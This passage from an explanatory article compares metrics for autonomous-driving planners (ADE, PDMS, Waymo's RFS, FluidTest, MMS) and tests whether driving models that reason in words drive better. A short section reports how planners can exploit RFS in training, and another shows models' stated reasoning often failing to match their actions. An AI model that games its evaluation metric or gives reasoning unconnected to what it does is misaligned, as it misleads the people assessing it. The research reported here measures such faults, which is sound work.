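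After five seconds, the braking car is 37.5 metres behind the recorded one. With four positions per second, its ADE is more than 13 metres. The car that hits the box stays within about 2 metres of the recorded path, so its ADE is below 2 metres and it scores much better than the car that brakes.

Recording more drivers and averaging the errors would not solve the problem. Suppose half of the drivers pass the box 2 metres to the left and half pass it 2 metres to the right. At the box, a plan that goes left is 0 metres from the first group and 4 metres from the second, for an average error of 2 metres. A plan that hits the box is 2 metres from both groups, so its average error is also 2 metres.

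A planner can even achieve a low error without seeing the road. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a small network that received only data such as the vehicle's own speed and past path. Its planned paths were about as close to the recorded ones as those of planners that used cameras or lidar.

A low error is also a poor predictor of how well a planner drives when its actions affect what happens next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the displacement errors of seven planners with their driving scores in Bench2Drive, the closed-loop test in CARLA. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a higher driving score, but the figures in its table give −0.14. With only seven planners, neither value is distinguishable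 from chance.

### A score made of rules

Another approach is to check a plan against rules of good driving. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind, based on recordings from nuPlan. A simulated car follows the plan for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Software then calculates the PDM Score (PDMS):

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

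Each term lies between 0 and 1. NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a crash with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC depends on the time to collision, and C on comfort. EP measures progress, the distance covered relative to what a rule-based planner could achieve safely. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

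PDMS does not depend on distance from the recorded path, so both the braking plan and the swerving plan can score well. But the software can only check for collisions with things that someone has labelled and tracked, and the flock of birds in WOD-E2E is difficult to label and track.

Suppose the labels don't include the birds. A plan that drives into the flock without slowing breaks no rule and can score 1. Another plan brakes so hard that it fails the comfort check, and it covers only 40% of the reference distance. Its score is (5 + 0 + 5 × 0.4) / 12, or 0.58.

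A justified move off the road scores even lower. If a driver puts two wheels on the verge to avoid a fallen scooter, drivable-area compliance (DAC) is 0 and so is the whole score, the same as for running over a pedestrian. A plan that stays on the road and hits a static obstacle gets 0.5 for no at-fault collisions (NC), so it could score up to 0.5 × 7/12, or 0.29, even with 0 for time to collision (TTC). Wang and colleagues explain that a later version of NAVSIM's score waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule, but this helps only if the recorded driver also drove onto the verge.

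In NAVSIM's mostly ordinary traffic, models now score close to human drivers. *DriveZero* (2026) reports the first end-to-end model to score above the recorded human drivers, who score 94.8 PDMS. A related model, which receives exact object positions instead of images, scores 95.8. Its advantage comes from progress, where it scores 91.5 and the humans score 87.5.

*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports that 61% of scenes had at least one candidate path with a higher PDMS than the human's. In the weighted part of the formula, all but 160 of the 45,413 human drives that scored below 95 lost points only for progress. A model can therefore beat the human score by driving farther in four seconds, which is weak evidence that it drives more safely.

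PDMS still predicts how well a planner drives in simulation much better than ADE does. Across eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and the driving score in Bench2Drive. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for the collision term. Bench2Drive also penalizes driving too slowly, which may explain part of the agreement. Bench2Drive does not test whether PDMS works for scenes with birds or emergency moves onto the verge.

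### Three rated paths per scene

For WOD-E2E, Waymo introduced the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which compares a plan with several paths that people have judged. (KITScenes LongTail, the German dataset, has its own multi-manoeuvre score, which the next section covers.)

Annotators first watch the 20-second recording and choose the critical moment, when the event is visible and the recorded vehicle has begun to respond. A prediction model then generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Software groups the paths by features such as speed and lane changes, then selects a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three of these, and at least one must show good driving.

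Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They may deduct more when several faults occur together. The best path in every scene has at least 6 points, which Waymo treats as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

These deductions are small for serious faults. Under the published rules, a path whose only fault is causing a collision would score 8 points, the same as a safe path with one unnecessary stop and one unnecessary lane change. Two major faults would reduce the score to 6, the minimum for a safe path. Raters may have been stricter in practice, but the published rubric does not require it.

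The choice of moment may also make the planner's task easier. The planner receives the recorded vehicle's movements over the previous four seconds, so if that vehicle has already started to brake, the input contains part of the answer.

### From a rated path to a score

Around each rated path, Waymo defines a tolerance zone at 3 seconds and another at 5 seconds. A plan may be up to 1.0 metre to either side and 4.0 metres ahead or behind at 3 seconds, and up to 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. The zones are smaller at low speed. For a rated path with an initial speed of v metres per second, the limits are multiplied by

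scale(v) = 0.5 if v is below 1.4

scale(v) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6 if v is between 1.4 and 11

scale(v) = 1 if v is 11 or more

This gives the following limits:

| Initial speed | Sideways and lengthways at 3 s | Sideways and lengthways at 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s | 0.50 m and 2.0 m | 0.90 m and 3.6 m |
| 6.2 m/s | 0.75 m and 3.0 m | 1.35 m and 5.4 m |
| 11 m/s or more | 1.00 m and 4.0 m | 1.80 m and 7.2 m |

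To score a plan, testers divide its sideways error by the sideways limit and its lengthways error by the lengthways limit. Let m be the larger of the two results. If m is no more than 1, the plan is inside the zone and gets the path's full rating. Outside the zone,

score = rating × 0.1^(m − 1)

Suppose that raters gave a path 8 points and that its initial speed is 6.2 m/s. The scale is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.8/9.6 = 0.75. At 3 seconds, a plan is 0.9 metres to one side of this path and 2 metres behind it. The two ratios are 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 and 2/3 = 0.67, so m is 1.2 and the score is

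8 × 0.1^0.2 ≈ 5.05

At 5 seconds, the plan is back inside the zone and gets 8. The mean is (5.05 + 8) / 2, or about 6.5.

The score falls steeply outside the zone. An error of 1.3 times the limit halves the score, so the plan in this example drops from 8 to 4 within 23 centimetres of the zone's edge.

According to the WOD-E2E paper, testers repeat this calculation for all three paths, take the best score at each of the two times, average those two scores and raise any result below 4 to 4. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page with the official challenge rules, instead describes matching the plan to the closest path. The two methods can give different scores when zones overlap. If a plan lies in the zones of two paths rated 9 and 5 but is closer to the path rated 5, it gets 9 under the paper's method and 5 under the page's. The leaderboard score is the average over the 11 scenario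 types.

Unlike ADE, RFS can reward more than one response to the box in the lane. If raters gave 10 points each to a path that brakes and a path that swerves, a plan close to either can score 10. But a good plan that resembles none of the three rated paths gets 4, the same as one that hits an oncoming truck. In one of Waymo's examples, a plan loses points for passing a cyclist much more slowly than the best-rated paths do.

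The zones can also be too generous. If the car should wait at a junction, a plan that rolls it 3.6 metres forward in five seconds still gets full marks, although the car might then be in the path of crossing traffic. At higher speeds, a plan may stop 7.2 metres beyond the rated path, which could put the car on a pedestrian crossing. Waymo made the lengthways limits four times as large as the sideways ones because distance is hard to judge from camera images.

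Because a scene's RFS can't fall below 4, an average can hide many failures. A planner with an average RFS of 8.0 could have scored 8 in every scene, or 10 in two-thirds of scenes and 4 in the rest.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

Poutine, a vision-language model adapted for driving, had the highest score, 7.986, in Waymo's 2025 challenge. Waymo's *Challenges* announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

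The highest published score on the hidden test set is now 8.135. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, achieved it with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, by adjusting how strongly this reasoning affects the path. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, reached 8.110 in November with a planner that has no language model. They also list ADE for their own planner and nine others, six of which appear here with Alpamayo:

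| Model | RFS | ADE over 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted | 8.135 | not listed |
| GGDriver | 8.110 | 2.68 m |
| DriveMA | 8.075 | 2.66 m |
| RAP | 8.043 | 2.65 m |
| Poutine | 7.986 | 2.74 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 3.57 m |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 2.96 m |
| DrivePI | 7.516 | 2.91 m |

The highest score has risen by only 0.15 points since Poutine. Differences of a few hundredths may be noise. If scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 1,505 test scenes has a standard error of about 0.05, twice the gap between the first two models. Testing all models on the same scenes removes some of this noise, but it is hard to tell how much without scene-by-scene results.

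The average also combines scene types that differ greatly in difficulty. *DriveMA* (2026) reports an average RFS of 8.060 for the smaller version of its model, but 7.251 on Spotlight, the type made up of specially selected difficult scenes.

Alpamayo's score of 8.135 does not show that it has caught up with human driving. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) calculated an RFS of 8.13 for the recorded drives, but that is on the validation set, and Alpamayo's score is from the test set. Scores on the two sets are not interchangeable, as an earlier version of Poutine scored 8.12 in validation and 7.91 in the test. The recorded drives are also not purely human, because Waymo collected them from both manual and autonomous driving.

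Plans can score higher than 8.13. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated 128 plans per scene with a model that can be told to turn, brake or change lane, then used the raters' labels to pick the best plan for each scene. The selected plans averaged 9.14, but a car on the road could not select plans this way because it has no rater labels.

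### How closely does RFS follow ADE?

Waymo's researchers found only a mild relation between RFS and ADE across 19 submissions. WayNet had one of the lowest ADEs but a much lower RFS than most other models. HMVLM had a higher ADE than many but one of the highest RFS scores. FROST-Drive had by far the highest ADE in the table but a higher RFS than AutoVLA and DrivePI.

The two scores agree more closely for the ten planners in the *GGDriver* comparison, where their rankings have a correlation of 0.83, with smaller errors ranked higher. This is partly because the leaderboard measures ADE from the highest-rated path instead of the recorded one, so a plan close to that path does well on both scores. This form of ADE takes the raters' judgement into account, but a planner that chooses another good path still gets a large error.

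### Training for the score

Many of the leading models used RFS itself in training. Rowe and colleagues used it as the reward when they refined Poutine on Waymo's labelled validation scenes. GGDriver uses it to train the component that chooses between candidate paths, and Seo and Joa used it to train their adjustments to Alpamayo.

Lu and colleagues point out that a model could exploit the score in two ways during training. RFS checks the plan only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path can stray between those times without lowering the score. It also uses only the best match among the three paths, so a model can learn to copy whichever highly rated path is easiest. Lu and colleagues therefore checked the plan every second and combined all three ratings during training, but they reported the standard RFS.

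One model was trained on 338 labelled scenes. On 100 others, its Rater Feedback Score (RFS) rose from about 7.7 to 8.2, and the share of its plans inside the tolerance zones rose from 54.7% to 68.0%. Its RFS on all 438 scenes rose much more, from 7.4 to 8.6. Some of the improvement evidently carried over to new scenes, but much of it was specific to the training scenes. Waymo hides the labels for its test set, which prevents direct training on them but doesn't fix the gaps in the scoring rule.

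### Does a plan add danger?

The main criticism of RFS comes from *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026), which presents a method called FluidTest. Annotators compare a plan with the recorded drive, which serves as the expert's answer, rather than giving the plan points. They decide whether the plan creates a threat that the expert's path does not, and may answer "not sure".

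The annotators can accept a plan that is far from the expert's path, as long as the difference adds no threat. A group of AI agents then assigns confirmed threats to 32 kinds, drawn from California's handbook for drivers. One agent proposes the kind of threat, another checks it through a series of fixed questions, and a third reviews the result. People decide the cases the agents cannot. The final score is the share of plans with no added threat:

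no-additional-threat rate = 1 − (scenes with an added threat / all scenes)

Sun and colleagues tested three planners, Poutine, RAP and an internal planner called VMA, on 151 scenes from WOD-E2E's validation set. They found added threats in 65% of Poutine's plans, 53% of VMA's and 51% of RAP's. Poutine added threats most often even though its plans were closest to the recorded path, with the lowest average displacement error (ADE), while RAP had the highest.

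A high RFS did not rule out a threat either. Sun and colleagues sorted the scenes into ten bands by RFS, and even in the highest band, 40% of the plans added a threat. In one scene, the expert yields to a cyclist on the left. Neither the raters' top-scored path nor the plan yields, yet the plan gets an RFS of 10. In another, the expert waits at a junction for the full five seconds, while both the top-rated path and RAP's plan creep into it. In a third, VMA's plan heads for the edge of the road in a sharp turn and still gets 10, although the rated path turns correctly.

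Changing the tolerance zones would not correct the fault in the first two scenes, which comes from the ratings. In the third scene, the fault is in the geometry, and stricter limits or more checkpoints could help catch it.

### How much of the 65% is dangerous?

Few of these threats are crashes. About a third of Poutine's plans had driving-quality faults, such as driving slowly for no visible reason, drifting sideways without a purpose or hesitating during a merge. About 17% posed a threat of collision. For RAP, the figures are 29% and 9%. The collision threats include plans that head towards an obstacle but don't reach it within five seconds. Sun and colleagues told the annotators to count any plausible future risk, so 65% is not a rate of unsafe driving in the everyday sense.

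The choice of scenes also affects the result. The 151 scenes are less than a third of the validation set. Sun and colleagues removed scenes with an obviously uncertain future, scenes where the expert kept a constant speed, and scenes with serious camera errors. Removing the constant-speed scenes probably raised the threat rates, because a planner has less to get wrong in them. With 151 scenes, the 95% confidence interval for Poutine's 65% is about 57% to 73%, and the difference between VMA and RAP is too small to matter.

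The Poutine in this test is also a reconstruction, because its developers had released neither code nor a trained model. It had an RFS of 7.89 on Waymo's test set, closer to the original Poutine's score before training on RFS than to its final score. The result therefore can't show whether that training made the plans safer.

Three of the five annotators were researchers on the project. They gave the same answer in 79% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The two outsiders were less consistent and had trouble working out the vehicle's motion from paths drawn on camera images. Two of the researchers had the same problem at first but improved after reading more examples. This suggests that people can learn the method, but it also means that the researchers agreed partly because they shared the team's idea of a threat.

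FluidTest also depends on the expert driving well. If the expert passes a parked van too fast and the planner copies this, the plan counts as adding no threat. If the planner slows down more than the expert did, an annotator may call the plan inefficient. Waymo's raters did not automatically treat the recorded drive as the best answer, and its RFS of 8.13 leaves room for other drives to score higher. Some of the disagreement between RFS and FluidTest may therefore come from different views of good driving, as well as from errors in RFS.

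### Do planners fail on the same scenes?

Sun and colleagues argue that a good measure should pick out scenes that are difficult for any planner. They compared the 10% of scenes where Poutine had its lowest RFS with the 10% where RAP had its lowest, and only 25% of the scenes were the same. Under FluidTest, Poutine also added a threat in 73% of the scenes where RAP did.

The two percentages are not comparable, because the FluidTest sets are far larger. A tenth of 151 scenes is about 16, so the 25% stands for four scenes. The FluidTest sets contain 80 scenes for Poutine and 63 for RAP, with 46 in common. (The headline rates of 65% and 51% would give about 98 and 77, so the overlap analysis must use a different version of the labels.) Large sets overlap more even by chance:

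| How the scenes were selected | Scenes per planner | Expected overlap by chance | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% by RFS | 16 and 16 | 11% | 25% |
| Lowest 50% by RFS | 76 and 76 | 50% | 70% |
| Added threat under FluidTest | 80 and 63 | 53% of RAP's set | 73% of RAP's set |

RFS and FluidTest produce about the same overlap when their sets are of similar size. Measured as a share of Poutine's threatened scenes, the overlap with RAP's was only 57.5%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that RFS reaches a similar overlap when they take half the scenes, but object that half the scenes can't be called a hard tail. The same objection applies to their own sets, which cover 53% and 42% of the scenes.

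Agreement between planners on which scenes are hardest may be a poor standard for choosing a measure. ADE would be the best choice by this standard, since the worst 10% of scenes for the two planners overlap by 56%. But two planners with different training may have different weaknesses, and an accurate measure should then show them failing in different scenes. A shared failure might also come from the test, for example if the recorded driver did something unusual that no planner could anticipate.

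The evidence from individual scenes is stronger. If a planner gets full marks for failing to yield to a cyclist, the score has an error, regardless of the results in the other 150 scenes.

### Waymo's evidence for RFS

Waymo does not appear to have replied to FluidTest, and developers still rank their planners by RFS. Waymo's researchers had already defended the score in the supplement to *WOD-E2E*. They put the ego vehicle on the rated paths in a simulator called Waymax, let the other road users react, and checked for collisions, driving off the road, wrong turns and lack of progress. The path with the highest rating was the best in the simulator 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path with the lowest ADE and about 33% for a random choice among the three paths.

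This is good evidence for the ratings, but the experiment tested only the rated paths. A planner's output usually lies some distance from all three, so its score depends on the tolerance zones, which the experiment did not test. The simulator also relied on rules much like those Waymo criticises in PDMS, including a check for leaving the road, so its results can't show whether the raters were right about the birds or the verge, where people's judgement should help most.

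The same experiment suggests a problem for FluidTest, which would use a recorded drive as the expert's answer even if that drive was poor. If Waymo measured ADE from the recorded drive, as is usual, the rated path closest to that drive was the best one in the simulator only about half the time. In some of the other cases, the recorded drive itself may have been poor.

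## Do models that reason in words drive better in rare scenes?

Some planners, including Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA on Waymo's leaderboard, write about the scene before they choose a path. Researchers call them vision-language-action models because they output a path as well as the text that a vision-language model produces.

General knowledge might help where driving data are scarce. A planner trained only on driving recordings may have no examples of a sofa in the road. A vision-language model has learned about sofas from pictures and text on the web, so it could write that the sofa will not move and that the car should slow down and steer around it. *UniUGP* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, attributes long-tail failures partly to "limited world knowledge" and uses a vision-language model as part of the remedy.

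Even if models that reason in words drive better in rare scenes, the reasoning may not be the cause. These models are often larger than older planners and trained on far more data, which could improve their driving even without written reasoning.

### How the multi-maneuver score works

Wagner and colleagues examined the question with KITScenes LongTail, their German dataset. They score each five-second plan with a multi-maneuver score (MMS), which resembles Waymo's RFS but uses fixed categories instead of raters' points. Each scenario has three reference paths. A plan that matches the expert's path gets 10 points, and one that makes the same manoeuvre about 20% too fast or too slow gets 7. A plan that makes a reasonable manoeuvre but ignores the navigation instruction gets 4, one that leaves the road without crashing gets 1, and one that crashes gets 0. In the first three categories, a plan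 can lose one point for jerky motion and another for a winding path.

Each reference path has a tolerance zone. If a plan's error d exceeds the limit λ, its similarity to the reference is

s = 1 − (d − λ) / λ

which reaches zero at twice the limit. Testers calculate s separately for the sideways and lengthways errors and use the smaller value. A plan that is 25% outside the zone of the "too slow" path has s = 0.75 and scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A plan that matches no reference gets 3.5, minus any deductions for comfort.

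MMS can penalise a crash more severely than RFS, which never falls below 4, but only if annotators have drawn a similar crash. A plan that crashes in another way can still score 3.5. The name also overstates what MMS rewards a little, because only the expert's own manoeuvre can score above 4. If the expert steered around a fallen box, a plan that stops safely in front of it scores about the same as one that ignores the instruction.

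Wagner and colleagues compared MMS with closed-loop driving scores, using SimLingo's drives in the simulated Bench2Drive test. The correlation with the driving score was 0.59 for MMS and −0.45 for distance from the expert's path. MMS is therefore the better guide to the score, but still a rough one, since it accounts for about 35% of the variation (the square of the correlation), compared with about 20% for distance. All the drives came from one model, so the comparison can't show whether MMS ranks different planners correctly.

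### Seven models on unfamiliar roads

The main comparison was zero-shot, meaning that no model had trained on KITScenes LongTail:

| Model | Reasoning model | MMS | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 10.90 m |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 10.04 m |
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 17.67 m |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 22.12 m |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.70 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.30 m |
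| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 2.51 m |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes, and three of the four score higher than every conventional model. But the fourth, AutoVLA, scores below UniAD and DMAD and has the largest distance error of all, so reasoning in words is not enough by itself to outscore conventional models.

The median scores are less impressive than the means. Five of the seven models, including Alpamayo 2, have a median of 3.5, the score for a smooth plan that matches none of the references. Epona and AutoVLA have a median of 2.5, the score for an unmatched plan with one comfort deduction. AutoVLA's low rank may therefore reflect rough paths as much as poor decisions.

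The models also differ in training data and size. Most of the dataset's long-tail categories cover things that are uncommon in nuScenes, the dataset used to develop UniAD and DMAD, so the test puts these two models at a disadvantage by design. Huang and colleagues list nuScenes at 5.6 hours of driving and the dataset NVIDIA released with its Alpamayo models at 1,700 hours, about 300 times as much. Alpamayo 1.5 is also large, with 10 billion parameters according to *Patronus* (2026).

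### Do the models do what they write?

In a second test, Wagner and colleagues compared each model's text with its planned path. They looked in the text for four actions: steering and speed change in the first three seconds, and the same in the last two. A small language model matched each action to the nearest of five steering or five speed commands, such as "decelerate slightly", and fixed rules sorted the planned path into the same commands.

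They also converted the written commands into a path, using a simple model of how a car moves, and scored that path with MMS. The last column below gives the share of disagreements in which the stated actions scored higher than the planned path, leaving out ties:

| Model | All four actions agree | MMS, planned path | MMS, stated actions | Stated actions better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
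| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |

The first four are driving models, the next three are for robots and other physical tasks, and the last three are general-purpose. The models carried out all their stated actions in only 3% to 50% of scenarios. The general-purpose models did no better overall when they reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

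Because all four actions must agree, a model can do most of what it writes and still have a low score in this column. OneVL's individual actions agreed 77% of the time, but all four agreed in only 39% of scenarios. That is close to the 35% (0.77^4) expected if the four were independent.

The figures for Alpamayo are harder to interpret because it writes only one sentence. A sentence about moving left around a stopped truck may contain nothing about steering four seconds later, but the matching method still has to choose a command for that moment. Wagner and colleagues found that the method reliably recognises reworded commands, but this does not show that it can handle missing ones. Some of Alpamayo's apparent disagreement may therefore come from commands that its sentence left out.

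For eight of the ten models, the stated actions scored higher than the planned path, though the gains for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash were within the variation between runs. Wagner and colleagues describe the typical fault as a good planner with a bad decoder, the part that turns the model's internal state into a path. They may be right, but the method they used to convert stated actions into paths gives those actions an advantage. They tuned it on expert drives from the training part of their dataset, so it produces paths suited to these roads and this score. Molmo2-ER, for example, rose from 2.15 to 3.49, almost exactly the score of a smooth plan that matches nothing. A fairer test would also turn each model's planned path into commands and pass those through the same conversion.

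### Removing or changing the text

In Alpamayo, the planned path can be largely independent of the text. A vision-language model first writes a sentence that links a driving decision to its cause, and a separate decoder then refines random noise into a path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the decoder receives both the sentence and the vision-language model's internal representation of its whole input, so it can rely on the images and give the sentence little weight.

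Wagner and colleagues tested this by hiding the reasoning from the decoder. Alpamayo 1.5's MMS rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81, and Alpamayo 2's from 5.06 to 5.10. AutoVLA also improved a little when it wrote no reasoning. OneVL got slightly worse without its reasoning, but it reasons in internal codes, and the text it displays doesn't affect the path. Nearly all these changes were close in size to the variation between runs.

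They then made the two Alpamayo models choose their words more and more randomly until the text was nonsense. Agreement between the text and the planned path fell sharply, but MMS fell much less. The models could still plan mostly sensible paths after writing strings of unrelated words and symbols.

Random text is unlike anything a working model would write, so Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, made more realistic changes. They reversed a decision, for instance by changing "left" to "right", or replaced it with one from another scene. To allow for a model that reacts to any new wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

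effect of meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

In all four driving models tested, changing the meaning moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did. This supports the earlier result, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. Even a one-metre shift, which can determine whether a car hits a cyclist, is small beside it.

Training can probably strengthen the link between text and path, but it has not removed the problem. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), NVIDIA gave Alpamayo 1.5 extra reinforcement learning to align its reasoning with its actions, but the model carried out all its stated actions in only 16% of scenarios. Seo and Joa's adjustments to the model produced the highest published RFS, which suggests that the best strength for this link is still an open question.

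### Learning from reasoning without writing it

The planning experiments in nuReasoning seem at first to contradict these results. Huang and colleagues tested nuVLA, a driving model built on a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained several versions with the same clips, design and training procedure, changing only whether the model also learned from reasoning labels. Of these, spatial labels give the positions, distances and movements of nearby objects. Decision labels describe what the driver did and the reason for it, and counterfactual labels mark other possible actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe.

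The planning score (NPS) is another open-loop score made of rules:

NPS = NC × DA × (0.3 × EP + 0.2 × Comf + 0.5 × HL)

NC covers collisions, DA staying on the road, EP progress and Comf comfort, much as in PDMS. HL (human-likeness) depends on how close the plan's endpoint is to the recorded one, and is 1 within a metre and 0 at eight metres or more.

nuVLA scored 64.98 out of 100 when trained without reasoning labels. It scored 70.64 with spatial labels, 70.91 with decision labels and 73.09 with all three kinds. The difference between no labels and all three kinds was about the same when Huang and colleagues averaged three training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. None of these versions wrote any text while planning.

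Judging by the average sub-scores, about half of the improvement came from fewer at-fault collisions and road departures. Most of the rest came from endpoints closer to the recorded drive, which is weaker evidence of better driving when a scene can be driven well in several ways.

Another version of nuVLA wrote out its reasoning and used it to plan. It scored 70.23, slightly below the 70.91 of the comparable version that wrote nothing. Each plan took 1.71 seconds instead of 0.20, so a car at 50 km/h would travel about 24 metres during planning instead of 3.

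These findings fit those from KITScenes LongTail if reasoning labels help mainly during training. To predict the labels, the model has to represent things like the distance to a pedestrian or the danger of a lane change. The path decoder can use the same representations, even if the model never puts them into words. Hiding the text from a trained model leaves these representations in place, so the path hardly changes. Wagner and colleagues did not retrain their models without reasoning labels, so their experiment can't show how much the labels contributed.

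The labels may have improved nuVLA's perception as much as its reasoning. Spatial labels, which mostly describe where things are and how they move, produced nearly as much improvement on their own as decision labels did. Some of that spatial information came from lidar, which nuVLA does not use as an input.

Models could write much less if the information matters more than the prose. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces sentences with two to six codes for driving actions. It reports better open-loop planning, especially for lane changes, with much less computation.

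### When one model instructs another

SteerVLA uses words more directly. One model writes its reasoning and then a short instruction, such as to slow down and move slightly left. A second model plans the path from the instruction and the camera image, but does not receive the reasoning.

On the Bench2Drive routes that Gao and colleagues call long-tail, almost all of SteerVLA's eight-point lead over SimLingo came from construction zones, traffic accidents and blocked intersections. The average score rose from 68.91 to 86.33 at accidents and from 76.86 to 100 at blocked intersections. It barely changed when a crossing car ran a red light, and it fell slightly when there was sudden braking ahead. Reasoning in words may be more useful when a car has to find a way around an obstruction than when it has to react at once. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there are so few routes for each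 kind of scene.

Gao and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered, but only on the full set of routes. Splitting SimLingo's task between two models, with the same kind of instructions, raised the driving score from 85.94 to 88.81. Adding more detailed instructions and written reasoning together raised it to 90.71. About 60% of the total gain came from the two-model design, and the rest could have come from the detailed instructions, the reasoning or both. Both systems learned from simulated driving in CARLA, so the result is weak evidence about events a model has never encountered.

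### Checking facts instead of trusting explanations

In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (November 2026), Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues tested the value of written facts more directly. They kept an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged and had a vision-language model list facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. A fixed rule then removed any candidate path that contradicted the list, such as one that crossed the stop line at a red light. This lets researchers trace every change in the path to a particular fact.

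Using the model's own facts, the rule raised the score by 2.4 points on navhard, a difficult NAVSIM test. A control that changed the path in the same scenes without using the facts also helped a little. The rule scored 2.0 points higher than this control, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. With exact facts from maps and human labels, the difference was 3.6 points and clearly above zero. Correct facts can therefore improve a plan, but the model often got them wrong, missing about a third of red lights in real images.

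Of the model's facts, Jain and colleagues used only the free distance in their full system, which also had other improvements. Using it helped mainly in scenes where the original planner failed, and made driving worse in others. They found no extra benefit in rare types of scene, where the model's facts were also less accurate. If general knowledge made up for missing driving data, it should have helped most in those scenes.

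Better labels might make the facts in a model's reasoning more accurate. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) adds labels to Waymo's WOD-E2E scenes that connect each step of the reasoning to something visible in the image. But labelling more rare scenes also means training on more of them, which makes it harder to tell whether any improvement came from general knowledge.

### General knowledge or more training data?

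The best evidence that general knowledge helps comes from models that were not built for driving. Given one front-camera image, the car's past path and an instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna scored an MMS of 4.05 and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 scored 4.40. The driving models UniAD and DMAD had images from all around the car and scored 3.29 and 3.52. Part of the difference may come from the past path, since a model that smoothly continues it will often get at least 3.5. Scoring a simple rule that only continues the past path would show how much the images and the reasoning add.

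The results from nuReasoning are less favourable. Alpamayo 1.5, which had not been trained on the dataset, scored 50.45, while a version of nuVLA trained on NAVSIM's mostly ordinary traffic, without reasoning labels, scored 52.63. That version probably had an advantage, because NAVSIM and nuReasoning both use recordings by Motional. Alpamayo lost most of its points for human-likeness. Its collision and road-keeping scores were similar to those of UniAD, which had been trained on nuReasoning, so it may have driven about as safely as UniAD but in an unfamiliar style.

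GGDriver, which has no language model, nearly matches the adjusted Alpamayo on Waymo's test of rare scenes. Strong results on this test evidently don't require reasoning in words.

The amount of driving data also has a large effect. When Huang and colleagues cut construction-zone clips from 42.8% to 20% of the training set, nuVLA's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. Removing these clips, a little under 30% of the total, lowered the score by about five points, while all the reasoning labels together had raised it by eight. The mix of scenes changed too, so quantity may not explain the whole loss. *UniUGP* uses more than ten driving datasets, including WOD-E2E, and credits its approach with better generalisation to the long tail. With that much additional data, little can be learned about the value of reasoning by comparing it with an older planner.

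The nuVLA experiments establish that reasoning labels improve planning when the training and test scenes come from the same collection, but not that the benefit extends to new kinds of event. The fully labelled nuVLA scored 72.73 on NAVSIM, compared with 81.95 for the version trained on NAVSIM, but Huang and colleagues list no NAVSIM result for a nuReasoning model without the labels.

Developers could test this by removing all footage of animals from a set of recordings and training two copies of the same model on the rest, one with reasoning labels and one without. If the copy trained with labels handled deer better, the labels would have helped with an event missing from its driving data. A third copy, without pretraining on web images and text, would show how much of the ability came from general knowledge.

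## How can anyone tell how much of the long tail a test set covers?

Testers can count what is in a test set, but to calculate its coverage as a percentage they also need some account of everything the vehicle might meet. They usually start with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which developers intend a system to drive, such as motorways in dry weather.

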